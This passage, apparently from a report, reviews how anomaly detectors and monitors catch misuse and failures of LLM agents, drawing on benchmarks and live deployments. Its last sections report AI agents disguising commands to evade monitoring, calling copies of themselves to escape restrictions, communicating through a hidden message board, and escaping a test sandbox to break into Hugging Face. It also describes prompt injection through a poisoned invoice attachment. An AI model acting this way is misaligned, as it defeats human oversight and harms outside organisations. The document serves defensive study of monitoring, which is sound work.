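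The company can use the same costs to decide when to skip the language model. Each day, the model saves 696 reviews, worth about €6,960, but misses 0.46 thefts that the detector had flagged. Ignoring the cost of running the model, it is therefore worthwhile only if an average theft costs less than about €15,000. For payments above that amount, the company should send the detector's alerts directly to a person.

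### One case instead of many alerts

If the detector sends a separate alert for each of the thief's four bank changes, four reviewers may each see one plausible change. Grouping the alerts by the hash of the account number shows one reviewer all four changes together, which makes the theft obvious.

Grouping alerts also reduces noise. When the company adds the tax-number check, the monitoring system may flag thousands of sessions for the same new step. A single alert with the release and the number of affected sessions is enough. But the company should group only alerts with the same cause, so that the group doesn't hide a theft on the same day. A session that contains both the new step and a changed bank account needs its own alert.

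Reviewers' decisions can prevent repeat alerts. If a supplier has hired a factoring company, the reviewer can mark that account as legitimate for that supplier. The exception should be narrow and have an end date, or a thief could later exploit it. It also helps to record "real but authorised" alerts separately from "false" ones, as ADR's analysts did, because only the false ones mean the detector itself needs work. If it flags an authorised security test, it worked but lacked information about the test.

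### What an alert must contain

An anomaly score alone leaves the reviewer to repeat the whole investigation. Google's alerts include a severity, an explanation and recommended actions, along with the names of the detectors that fired and links to the relevant OpenTelemetry records. For the poisoned invoice, a useful alert might look like this:

```
SEVERITY   High: four payments at risk, total €38,400
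DECIDE BY  17:00 today, when the bank receives the payments
WHAT       Invoice agent changed bank details for 4 suppliers
           to the same account between 09:14 and 09:52
WHY        No phone call recorded for any of the changes
           New account number came from an emailed attachment
           Sender's domain had never written to us before
REQUESTER  None: incoming mail started all four sessions
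DONE       All four payments are on hold
INNOCENT   The suppliers may share a factoring company
IF UNSURE  Phone the suppliers on the numbers from last year
EVIDENCE   Sessions A-88, A-91, A-97, A-102; mail 7f31
```

The reviewer uses the deadline to decide which alert to open first. The alert includes an innocent explanation because a reviewer who sees only incriminating facts tends to find them convincing. Using last year's phone numbers keeps the reviewer from calling a number on the thief's invoice.

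If a language model writes the explanation, the facts in it should come directly from the log. The model has read the thief's attachment, which could contain a false claim such as "this change has already been approved", and might repeat it. A reviewer can check the explanation against the log only if the alert links to the log.

### Judging early or late

A monitor that waits to alert has more evidence, but the harm may already be done. In the poisoned session, little looks wrong when the agent opens the attachment. When the agent tries to update the supplier record, a monitor can detect the new account number and its source. The link to the other three suppliers appears only as their sessions finish over the next hour.

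The detector in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* evaluates only finished sessions, which suits audits and investigations. The paper notes that evaluating each call as it happens would require a policy for acting on partial evidence.

*AgentForesight* (2026) tested language models on this harder task. Each model followed a run by several agents and had to raise an alarm at the step where the run went wrong. The study's own model, trained for this task, gave false alarms on 2.4% of safe runs and chose the right step in 59.5% of failing ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest commercial model in the comparison, gave false alarms on 43.2% of safe runs, and the small Gemma3-4B did so on 97.6%. Training clearly helps, but the percentages imply only 169 safe runs, so 2.4% is just four false alarms. At a 2.4% rate, the invoice company would still get about 240 false alarms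 a day.

Delaying an action is often easier than judging it sooner. The company can let the agent file a payment request immediately but wait to send the money until 17:00, after checking the day's sessions together. This doesn't work for actions that take effect at once, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger, so the company has to check those before the agent makes the call.

How quickly a review must happen depends on the action. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes monitoring of coding agents inside AI labs, where tens of cases a week reach a person about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. That would be soon enough for a payment due at 17:00 but too late for a leaked password. Google's service also runs alongside the agent, so it doesn't delay the call it is analysing. If a finding's severity and probability exceed set limits, the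 application can block later calls.

### Matching the response to the severity

At a precision of 23%, most alerts are still false. If the company stopped the agent for half an hour after each alert, it would lose up to seven hours of the agent's work a day to the 14 false ones. Automatic responses should therefore be easy to undo, and the stronger ones should require stronger evidence.

| Response | When to use it | Example | Cost of a mistake |
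|---|---|---|---|
| Log it | Unusual, but little possible harm | 60 calls in one session, all invoices with valid orders | Almost none |
| Ask a person | One risky action that can wait | A new bank account with no recorded phone call | A late payment |
| Limit permissions | Several related signs of misuse | Four suppliers moved to one account | Staff make bank changes by hand |
| Stop the agent | The agent or its credentials may be under someone else's control | The agent's account logs in from an unknown machine | All invoices wait |

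*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests pausing risky actions until someone verifies that the user approved them, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. It also suggests letting users request a human review when a monitor blocks their agent. In the invoice company, the agent's user may be a clerk who didn't start the session, so it is better to ask the supplier. An older paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, proposes rules for how long to wait before responding to alarms, because acting on every alarm is wasteful when most are false, and ignoring them makes the detector useless.

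Limiting permissions is probably the most underrated response. If the invoice agent loses only its right to edit supplier records, it can still do nearly all its work, because just 1 session in 500 needs that right. Someone still has to hold payments to the four changed accounts, since removing the right doesn't reverse the edits.

For the most serious cases, AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends a fixed order:

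1. Save the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. Revoke its credentials with a rule that denies every action, but keep the account itself for investigators.
3. Notify the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they switch to a safe fallback.

Stopping an agent may erase its working memory, so it is important to save the evidence first. But an attacker can keep using the agent while the evidence is being saved. If the agent is sending out data, the company could first block its network connections, which leaves the memory intact. AWS also warns against stopping the agent's process without revoking its credentials, since someone could restart it with the same permissions.

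AWS wants compromised agents isolated automatically within minutes, because they can do a lot of damage while people arrange a manual shutdown. But someone who learns what triggers the automatic shutdown could halt the company's payments at will by sending a few suspicious invoices. A fallback that passes invoices to staff limits the damage. AWS also advises requiring more than one person to approve a restart and testing the whole procedure every quarter.

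### Does anomaly detection work outside the laboratory?

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors for computer networks while hardly anyone used them in practice. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising more of what it has already seen, whereas finding new attacks means recognising what it hasn't. They gave several further reasons:

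- **Errors are expensive.** A bad book recommendation costs almost nothing, but each false alarm takes an analyst's time and each missed attack can be serious.
- **A deviation has no obvious meaning.** The detector reports that traffic is unusual, and the analyst has to work out whether it matters.
- **Normal traffic varies enormously.** Harmless oddities appear all the time.
- **Good tests are hard to run.** Realistic data is scarce, partly because organisations don't want to share it.

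All four apply to agents. The merged suppliers' batch is a harmless oddity, and the 710 false alerts show what errors cost.

An agent leaves far more meaningful records than a network does. A network monitor may record only an encrypted connection, while the invoice agent's monitor can record the request, the attachment and the new account number, and compare them with a written description of the agent's job. The company can then use a language model to explain why the session looks wrong. Testing is also easier, because the company can run a copy of the agent on thousands of test invoices with planted attacks. And the behaviour of an agent with one job varies much less than that of a network with thousands of users.

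Abbasi and colleagues' results support part of this reply. Detectors they trained on one set of agent sessions did no better than guessing on another (AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52), as Sommer and Paxson would predict. AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither set and judges a session against the user's request instead of past sessions, reached an AUROC of 0.930.

But most of its alerts would still be false. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 9.6% of AlignmentCheck's alerts would be real, using an open-weight model and the released decision rule. At the invoice company's attack rate of 5 in 10,000, the same error rates would bring that down to about 0.26%. A newer model might do considerably better, but for most of its alerts to be real, it would need a false-positive rate that few detectors have come near.

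Sommer and Paxson also recommended looking for a narrow, well-understood kind of attack instead of anything unusual, and I think that advice suits agents best. Monitoring a general assistant for "odd behaviour" runs into almost every difficulty they list. For the invoice agent, a check on new bank accounts covers so few sessions that a person could review them all, even if the detector were no better than guessing.

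## How well detectors do in tests

Researchers test a detector on recorded sessions, each labelled to show whether something went wrong. Public logs of real attacks on agents are scarce, so researchers create the sessions for most tests. Published scores range from worse than guessing to 98%, but the design of a test can change a score as much as the choice of detector.

### Twenty-five detectors on the same errors

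*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tests 25 detectors on one large set of labelled actions by agents solving puzzles in simulated escape rooms. One agent picks out the real clue and the right instrument from among fakes, another works out the number hidden in the clue, and a third adds that number to the instrument's reading.

In one room, the clue is a pair of short Python programs that give the number 16. The agents must add a million to it and raise a thermometer that reads 88°C by the total, for a correct final reading of 1,000,104°C. The room also contains a note with a program that can't run because its brackets don't match, and a second thermometer that shows −218°C although the room is comfortable.

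The software that generates a room also generates the right answer for every action, so a simple program can label each action as correct or wrong. This makes the labels almost free, whereas the researchers estimate that human labelling cost about $9 per trace for one earlier dataset and $38 per trace for another. They can also generate new rooms and traces whenever a new model appears.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 each attempted 200 rooms, with and without tools for converting units. Four of them did so at three settings of randomness, for a total of 5,200 traces. The rooms were hard, with Opus 4.8 solving 48% of them and GPT-4.1 only 17%. The detector tests used the least random runs, which contain 17,180 labelled actions, 19.7% of them wrong.

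The researchers call every wrong action an anomaly, but many of these mistakes are common. The agents got the last calculation wrong 43% of the time, so a detector that looks for rare behaviour has little to find there. That may explain some of the poor results below.

### How much labels help

The detectors differed mainly in what they could learn from:

| What the detector learned from | Best method | AUROC |
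|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled actions | Isolation forest | 0.54 |
| Instructions only (zero-shot language models) | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.60 |
| Normal actions only | DOMINANT | 0.70 |
| Normal actions and 5% of the labelled errors | DeepSAD | 0.80 |
| Labels for all training actions | XGBoost | 0.88 |

XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of the earlier ones. DOMINANT represents the agents and their messages as a graph, learns to reconstruct normal graphs, and gives a high anomaly score to anything it reconstructs badly. TAM and BlindGuard also learn only from normal actions, but they scored about 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

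The fourth row is probably the most useful for a company. Five per cent of the errors in the training data is about 135 examples, which a few reviewers could label in a week or two. With those labels, DeepSAD did nearly as well as the fully supervised methods.

The zero-shot language models read the whole trace and a description of what counts as an error, but saw no examples. Four versions of Google's open Gemma 4 model scored between 0.54 and 0.60, and the largest did no better than a much smaller one. Adding three normal and three wrong examples to the prompt raised the largest model's score from 0.59 to 0.63. The test didn't include any of the leading commercial models as detectors, so its results are weak evidence of how well the best language models can do. However, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites a similar result from τ²-bench, a set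 of customer-service tasks. Researchers tried five language models with five prompting strategies each, and none scored above 0.65 at recognising runs that only appeared to succeed.

AUROC also makes these detectors look more useful than a reviewer would find them. Ma and colleagues turned scores into alerts by flagging exactly as many actions as the test set contained errors. This makes precision and recall equal, and for XGBoost both were about 59%. The published figures imply that XGBoost also flagged about 9% of correct actions. DOMINANT found only 27% of the errors. A live monitor could do worse, because its operators wouldn't know in advance how many errors to expect.

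### Planning errors and first errors

The hardest rooms have four puzzles, and solving one can lock or unlock the instruments for the others. A planning agent chooses the order in which to solve them. In one such room, only two orders work, and both begin with the compass. If the agents start with the scale, they get stuck some moves later with every remaining instrument locked, although that first move looks harmless because it locks nothing.

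The detectors' average AUROC for these choices was 0.51, practically the same as guessing. A bad choice is a permitted move in the correct format, and every planning error in the dataset came before a puzzle that the agents went on to solve. Most of the conventional detectors received token counts, response times and a numerical summary of the text so far. None of these shows what a choice will lock three moves later, so a detector would have to plan ahead to judge the choice.

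An ordinary program can do this perfectly by trying every order, since four puzzles have only 24 possible orders. The researchers used such a search to build the rooms. Where an agent's owner can write down a task's rules, checking the plan against them should work much better than looking for odd behaviour.

The researchers also examined puzzles in which several actions failed, to see whether detectors catch the first error before it spreads. The table gives the share of errors that each method found:

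| Method | First error | Middle errors | Last error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (all labels) | 38% | 65% | 67% |
| DeepSAD (5% of errors labelled) | 29% | 46% | 61% |
| Isolation forest (no labels) | 41% | 67% | 5% |
| Average of all 25 | 29% | 47% | 29% |

First errors are clearly the hardest for methods that learn from labels, probably because the agent's input is still correct at that point and only one value in its output is wrong. Later steps contain the wrong value and its consequences, which a detector trained on labelled failures can learn to recognise. Methods without labels had at least as much trouble with last errors, which are often failures of the final calculation and therefore too common to stand out.

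A first error's position in the chain matters less than these figures suggest. Detectors found first errors at most 4 percentage points less often than they found all failures in the same types of action. Much of the difficulty seems to come from the types of action that tend to fail first, such as choosing a clue.

If this pattern holds for other agents, an alert will often point to the wrong step. Suppose one agent misreads a supplier number and another then pays the wrong supplier. The monitor is more likely to flag the payment than the misreading, so the reviewer will have to trace the error back.

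### Metadata against content

The escape rooms contain honest mistakes but no attackers. Zavrak's *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* tests detectors on attacks instead, mainly with the RAS-Eval dataset. The dataset covers 80 tasks, such as managing files and searching the web, and has 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions. The attacker changes the arguments the agent sends to a tool, the tool's response, or both. For example, the attacker might change a tool's response to a safety check from "true" to "false".

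Zavrak gave the same neural network two different descriptions of each session:

- **Metadata:** the name of each tool, a hash of its arguments and the length of its response. The AUROC was 0.640.
- **Content:** embeddings of the arguments and responses, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The AUROC was 0.917.

The attacks mostly changed the text inside the calls rather than the choice of tools, so metadata contained little evidence of them. The metadata score is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.106 across three runs. Still, the gap is large enough to matter for a company that keeps OpenTelemetry's defaults, which leave out arguments and responses.

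XGBoost did better than the neural network, with an AUROC of 0.975 on content. It received only the average and maximum of each number in the embeddings across a session, without the order of the calls. On this dataset, order therefore added little information beyond the text.

The 0.975 is less impressive for two reasons. First, XGBoost's AUROC fell to 0.758 on ATBench, a second dataset with 2,084 different tools and typically two or three calls per session. It caught 64% of attacks there and flagged 27% of harmless sessions. Second, the harmless sessions in the RAS-Eval training data come from eight backbone models, but all the attacks target one, glm-4-flash, so a detector could learn to recognise that model's writing style instead of the attacks. Zavrak showed that metadata doesn't identify the model, but couldn't rule out that the text does.

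### Why a changed argument is hard to notice

Detection on RAS-Eval depended strongly on what the attacker changed. With content features, the neural network caught 87% of sessions in which the attacker changed both arguments and responses, 82% of those with only responses changed, and 36.8% of those with only arguments changed.

An embedding represents the general meaning of a text, so it changes little when only a file path or document number changes. When the response changes too, the detector has a second and often longer text to compare. The 36.8% comes from 21 of 57 sessions in a single run, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 26% to 50%. The paper gives no such breakdown for XGBoost, which might do better.

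This weakness matters for the invoice agent because the decisive evidence of the theft is that one account number replaced another. The two numbers would have nearly identical embeddings but completely different keyed hashes. A company that wants to protect account numbers should therefore compare them exactly, and use embeddings for tasks they suit, such as detecting instructions in an attachment.

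### Tests that reward memory

Researchers usually divide their data at random, train a detector on one part and test it on the rest. With agent sessions, this can give very misleading results because the same task may appear in both parts.

Suppose testers attack the invoice agent in 95 of 100 sessions that handle credit notes, but in only 5 of 100 that handle ordinary invoices. The agent uses different tools for credit notes. On a random split, a detector that flags every session with those tools would be right 95% of the time, although it has learned nothing about attacks. If the testers kept all credit notes out of the training data, the detector couldn't learn this shortcut.

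Zavrak measured the effect by dividing RAS-Eval in both ways and testing a second neural network:

| Features | AUROC, new tasks in the test | AUROC, random split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 | 0.258 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 | 0.101 |

Metadata gained most because tool names practically identify the task. Someone who saw only the random-split results would conclude that metadata is almost good enough and might decide not to store content at all.

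Whether a random split is misleading depends on what the company wants to know. The invoice agent will handle the same few tasks next month as this month, so a test on familiar tasks can be reasonable for it. But the share of attacks within each task must be realistic, because the shortcut works only when some tasks contain far more attacks than others. The test on new tasks is more relevant for a general assistant that receives new kinds of request every day.

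The supervised results in *MAADBench* may have a related problem. The paper split its data by action, not by room or trace, so a detector could train on one action and be tested on the next one in the same run. Most of the conventional detectors also received a summary of all the text so far, which would be very similar for both actions. If the first action was a labelled error, the detector might recognise the run and guess that the next was wrong too. Nobody has measured how much this raised XGBoost's score of 0.88, which could be done by holding out whole rooms for testing.

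### When the label follows from the features

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report some of the highest scores in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. They recorded two multi-agent systems, one that answers stock market questions and one that researches and writes documents. The detectors used 16 features, including token counts, response times and the number of steps.

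| System and method | Accuracy | Errors found | Normal sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market, XGBoost | 98.0% | 425 of 438 | 1 of 271 |
| Stock market, SVDD | 96.5% | 422 of 438 | 9 of 271 |
| Writing, XGBoost | 94.8% | 85 of 86 | 6 of 49 |
| Writing, SVDD | 89.6% | 84 of 86 | 12 of 49 |

SVDD learns only from normal sessions, by drawing the smallest possible boundary around them. The last column is calculated from the published precision, recall and counts of missed errors. It shows that accuracy can be almost 90% even when the false-positive rate is 24%. This is possible because nearly two-thirds of the test sessions were anomalous. For the stock market system, the paper gives a total of 4,275 sessions, which is probably a misprint for 4,725. The larger figure is the product of 525 questions, three prompts and three backbone models, and it matches the number of normal and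 anomalous sessions combined.

The main weakness is the definition of a failure. A session counts as anomalous if any agent or tool ran more than once, if the session departed from the path an expert expected, or if a span recorded an error. The features include the total number of steps and the number of different steps. If the total is higher, a step was repeated and the session is anomalous by definition. To a large extent, XGBoost only had to learn this labelling rule, which could be written in one line.

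The rule also doesn't match what most people would call a failure. It would count an agent as anomalous for looking up two suppliers, even if the user had asked about both. And a recorded error is not silent, since ordinary monitoring would catch it.

SVDD also missed all 13 of the anomalies that XGBoost missed in the stock market test. Pathak and colleagues found that these sessions tended to be short, with no repeated steps or recorded errors, but had taken a wrong path. They are much closer to the failures in the paper's title. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* similarly notes that an agent that leaves something out still produces ordinary text and tool calls, so the shape of the run barely changes.

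The repeated questions create another possible shortcut. Each of the 525 questions appears nine times in the data, and the paper doesn't report keeping all nine in the same part of the split. If they were scattered, most test questions also appeared in the training data.

### Errors that researchers plant

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, created errors deliberately, so they knew exactly where each one began. They took correct runs from 13 tasks, altered one step in each run, and had a language model write the rest as if the error had happened. Some altered steps contain a false conclusion or a wrong argument. Others send the agent on a pointless detour or make it continue after the task is finished.

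Pairing every altered run with its original gave 63,484 runs, and the researchers kept 10% for testing. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to decide whether a run contains an error and to name the first bad step:

| Model | Macro-F1 | Error located |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without training | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD (trained Qwen3-4B) | 81.8% | 53.8% |

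Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for normal and altered runs. If the published precision and recall refer to altered runs, TrajAD raised false alarms on about 17% of normal runs.

What the model learned seems to carry over to new kinds of task. When the researchers trained it without any tasks set in simulated physical environments and then tested it on those tasks, macro-F1 was 83.1%, against 83.8% for a model trained on every kind of task. The score for finding the exact step fell more, from 52.5% to 38.3%. So a company might reuse such a detector to raise alerts on a new agent, but would need examples from that agent before relying on it to undo the right step.

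In early tests with planted errors, models named the right step about 71.5% of the time but often didn't identify what was wrong with it. The researchers had deliberately placed most errors in the middle of a run, which probably made the position easier to guess. They therefore began requiring the model's description of the error to resemble the real one, and the scores in the table use this stricter measure.

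A similar shortcut may remain in the yes-or-no judgement. A language model wrote the later part of each altered run, while the normal runs are originals, so the two may differ in style. In a review of 500 runs, people agreed with the labels about 95% of the time, but that doesn't rule out a difference in style. A good control would have the same model rewrite the second half of normal runs without adding an error. If TrajAD flagged many of those, it would be reacting to the writing.

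### A detector that never cleared a harmless session

The studies so far trained on a reasonable amount of normal work, but *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2025) describes a model that did not. Del Rosario trained an 8-billion-parameter security model on 80,851 examples, including 35,026 artificial traces of attacks and rule violations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. He wanted the model to recognise attacks in which each step looks harmless, such as one agent querying a database, a second compressing the result and a third uploading it.

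On a quiz of 70 multiple-choice questions about security, the trained model scored 74.3%, up from 42.9% before training. He then gave it 30 traces to classify as benign, suspicious or malicious:

| Actual type | Called benign | Called suspicious | Called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 harmless traces | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 attacks | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The model labelled two-thirds of the harmless traces and 60% of the attacks "malicious", so it was slightly more likely to flag harmless work than an attack. In one of those harmless traces, an agent produced a routine report by querying a database, making a PDF and emailing it. If "suspicious" also counts as an alert, the model flagged all 30 traces, so its alerts did not distinguish attacks from harmless work.

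The test used only 15 harmless traces, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere between 42% and 85%, but even 42% would be too high for practical use. The result is also a good reason to distrust quizzes as tests of a monitor, because the quiz measures only whether a model knows what data theft is, and a monitor also has to recognise normal activity.

Del Rosario blames the training data, which he estimates was 90% about attacks. That explanation is plausible, but the figure doesn't fit his own list of sources, in which about 24% of the examples come from collections on general helpfulness and factual accuracy. The 90% may describe only the traces. He also tried a longer prompt, in which he told the model that most business workflows are harmless and included a worked example of a harmless report, but the results didn't change at all. He concludes that prompting cannot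 correct the bias, but one alternative prompt and 30 traces are too little evidence for that. He proposes next to retrain the model on equal numbers of harmless and malicious traces, which would test his explanation.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked together

It is tempting to put these results in order, with 98% at the top. The table shows why that would be a mistake:

| Study | What counts as bad | What the detector judges | Share bad | Headline result |
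|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Wrong answers in a puzzle | One action | 20% | AUROC 0.88 |
| Zavrak | Altered arguments or responses | A whole session | 86% | AUROC 0.975 |
| Pathak and colleagues | Repeated steps, unexpected paths, recorded errors | A whole session | 62–64% | Accuracy 98% and 95% |
| TrajAD | Planted mistakes | A whole run, and the first bad step | 50% | Macro-F1 82% |
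| Del Rosario | Attacks and rule violations | A whole session | 50% | 67% of harmless traces flagged |

A detector that is excellent at finding loops could be useless against theft, because a confused agent may repeat itself or run into error messages, while a successful attacker wants the session to look ordinary. In the poisoned invoice example, the agent repeats no tool and records no error, so two of the three rules that Pathak and colleagues used would label the session normal. The third would catch it only if the expert's expected path left out supplier updates.

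XGBoost's 9% false-positive rate in the escape rooms is for single actions rather than whole sessions. If errors were independent, that rate would produce at least one false flag in about 43% of the invoice agent's good sessions. But flagging single actions shows reviewers where in a session to look.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless sessions. A program that flagged everything would be 86% accurate on RAS-Eval and 62% accurate on the stock market data, but only 20% accurate on the escape-room actions. AUROC doesn't depend on the mix, but two detectors with nearly the same AUROC can have very different false alarm rates. On RAS-Eval, XGBoost scored 0.975 and a random forest, which averages many independent decision trees, scored 0.974. At the standard threshold, XGBoost flagged 7% of harmless sessions and the random forest flagged 19%.

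The same caution applies to the TraceAegis and Intent Profile results. TraceAegis's F1 score of 0.965 comes from a clinic agent with a fixed workflow, and the Intent Profile's AUROC of 0.949 mostly reflects how well it separates successful attacks from failed ones.

A fair comparison requires testing every detector on the same sessions, with the same labels and split. *MAADBench* comes closest to this, and its 25 results can reasonably be compared with one another, but the ranking depends on the measure. DOMINANT had a higher AUROC than a one-class support vector machine (0.70 against 0.60), but at the threshold the researchers used, the support vector machine found slightly more errors (29% against 27%).

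### Conditions that none of these tests covers

**Rare harm.** Bad cases make up between 20% and 86% of these datasets. A company could estimate precision for its own rate of attacks if it had a reliable false-positive rate, but these tests contain too few normal sessions to provide one. The invoice company would need a false-positive rate of about 0.046% for half of its alerts to be real. To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets that rate, a test would need about 6,500 normal sessions, and the detector could flag none of them. The test on RAS-Eval had roughly 120 normal sessions, so a single false alarm would give a rate of about 0.8%. TrajAD's test had about 3,200 normal runs, about half the number needed.

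A company with a busy agent can easily collect 6,500 harmless sessions, since the invoice agent produces that many in 16 hours. Making sure they really are harmless is harder. But if a detector flags only 20 of them, a person can read those 20 in an afternoon, which is enough to establish the false-positive rate even if nobody reads the rest.

**Change over time.** None of the studies trains a detector on one period and tests it on a later one, so their scores only show how well a detector works when it is first deployed. The escape-room software can generate new traces for each new model, so researchers could train a detector on GPT-4.1's runs, test it on GPT-5.4's, and measure how much its performance drops. Ma and colleagues suggest studying this kind of change but have so far trained on all five models together. Their results give some reason for concern, because one language-model detector's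 AUROC differed by up to 0.38 depending on which backbone model produced the traces.

Every detector in these studies receives only the record of one session or run, so none can check a mail log, compare two sessions or look for a missing phone call. The tests leave out most of the evidence that exposed the invoice thief. A company that links its records might do considerably better than these scores suggest, but it might also do worse, because linking records produces false matches.

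Testing event correlation would take a simulated company with a mail server, a supplier register and a payment system, several weeks of ordinary work, and a few attacks spread over different sessions and days. The ordinary work would have to include legitimate activity that looks suspicious, such as four suppliers hiring the same factoring company in one week and so having their payments sent to the same bank account. Without such cases, a rule that flags every shared bank account would get a perfect score.

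## What use in live systems has shown

Live systems include the ordinary work that laboratory tests lack, but nobody has labelled the sessions as good or bad in advance. A company learns that a session was bad only if someone reviews it or an outsider complains. Results from live use therefore mostly cover sessions that a detector flagged, and the best evidence about what detectors miss comes from incidents.

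### Why authorised work looked risky

In the Snowflake review described earlier, 21 of the 610 flagged sessions (3.4%) were confirmed detections, and 561 (92%) were authorised work. Even if all 28 unresolved cases were harmful, precision would be only 8%.

Snowflake reported that most of the legitimate sessions were security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, telemetry analysis or code optimisation. An engineer might ask an agent why a service can't read a database, for example, and the agent would list accounts, test permissions and open configuration files, as an intruder would. The commands alone don't show the difference, which is who made the request and whether they had the authority. The detector's confidence was also a poor guide to whether a session was legitimate, so reviewers had to read the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the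 outcome.

The review can't measure recall, and a small check of unflagged sessions would hardly help. Suppose the detector had screened 100,000 sessions, and reviewers checked 1,000 random unflagged ones and found nothing wrong. Up to 0.3% of the unflagged sessions, or about 300, could still plausibly be bad. With 21 confirmed detections, recall could be anywhere from 7% to 100%.

Snowflake does not present these figures as production accuracy. It cites an accuracy of 98.2% in its plans for faster models, but a program that never flags a session would be more accurate if fewer than 1.8% of sessions are harmful.

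### Thirty alerts from 1.8 million prompts

Salesforce, a business-software company, has reported that users send about 1.8 million prompts a day to Agentforce, its platform for agents, and that its anomaly detector reduces these to fewer than 30 alerts that need action. The figures appear in *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a set of notes based on the transcript of a conference talk by two of the company's security data scientists, Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang (Handelman (2026), in *[un]prompted 2026*).

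The ratio of one alert to 60,000 prompts doesn't measure the system's accuracy, since picking 30 prompts a day at random would give the same ratio. The notes don't include recall or precision, but they do show that the workload is manageable. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, from the same collection, reports more than 12,000 active agents a day, so an average agent triggers an alert about once in 400 days.

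The detector compares activity with the past behaviour of the user, the agent and the customer's organisation, then combines the three results. According to the notes, an anomaly on all three levels is "statistically near-impossible by chance", but this is true only if the levels vary independently. A single event can affect all three. For example, when two suppliers merge, a clerk, an invoice agent and the whole company may all behave unusually on the same day.

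Salesforce also tried scoring the complexity of database queries, on the theory that a thief would write complex ones. That failed because agents write their own queries, so the score reflected an agent's design rather than anyone's intent. Measuring how much data an agent read and how sensitive that data was proved more useful.

The system needs about 14 days of history to build a baseline for a new agent, and its alerts arrive 12 to 24 hours after the activity. If the invoice company's payments went out at 17:00 each day, many of those alerts would come too late to stop a theft. Salesforce plans to score sessions as they happen.

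### How OpenAI monitors its own coding agents

OpenAI has a faster system for monitoring the coding agents its staff use. The company says it covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic and sends serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. When OpenAI described the system in 2026, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most capable models. The monitor read everything the agent had seen and done, including the agent's written reasoning.

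Over five months, OpenAI's monitor examined tens of millions of sessions, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. It detected agents that disguised commands to get past monitoring, called other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. About 1,000 conversations, or roughly seven a day, triggered moderate alerts, and many were tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation triggered the highest-level alert, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent covertly pursues its own goal.

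The absence of top-level alerts could mean that nothing that serious happened, or that the monitor missed it. As its one check, OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because employees report only what they notice, and an agent that hid its behaviour well might escape both them and the monitor. The share of planted attacks that the monitor caught would be a better measure.

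The 99.9% figure also applies only to internal coding. OpenAI's agents worked in training runs and evaluations too, where this kind of monitoring was much less developed, and the company's most serious known incident began there.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Agents escaped from it and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, which includes these earlier signals:

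| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
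| 5 July | An alert after an outage led responders to an unauthorised administrator account | OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI investigated and linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The 27 June alert gave OpenAI early warning, two weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals that the company missed or failed to act on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the response. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

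The first three signals involved the same service, a store of software packages called Artifactory. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using it as a message board. Eight days later, other signs of misuse appeared there, but the people in charge had not learned why the message board mattered. If OpenAI had grouped the alerts by service, one reviewer might have seen a single growing case instead of three separate problems.

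The 19 July alert was triggered by later activity against OpenAI's own systems, not by the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI connected the agents to that attack only after responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its records. Neither company could have confirmed the link so quickly from its logs alone.

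### Would today's monitor have stopped it?

OpenAI says its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans at length. But OpenAI made this judgement afterwards, when it knew what to search for, and the technical report doesn't give the monitor's false-positive rate. An alert would have helped only if someone had stopped the test in response, and nobody did so on 27 June.

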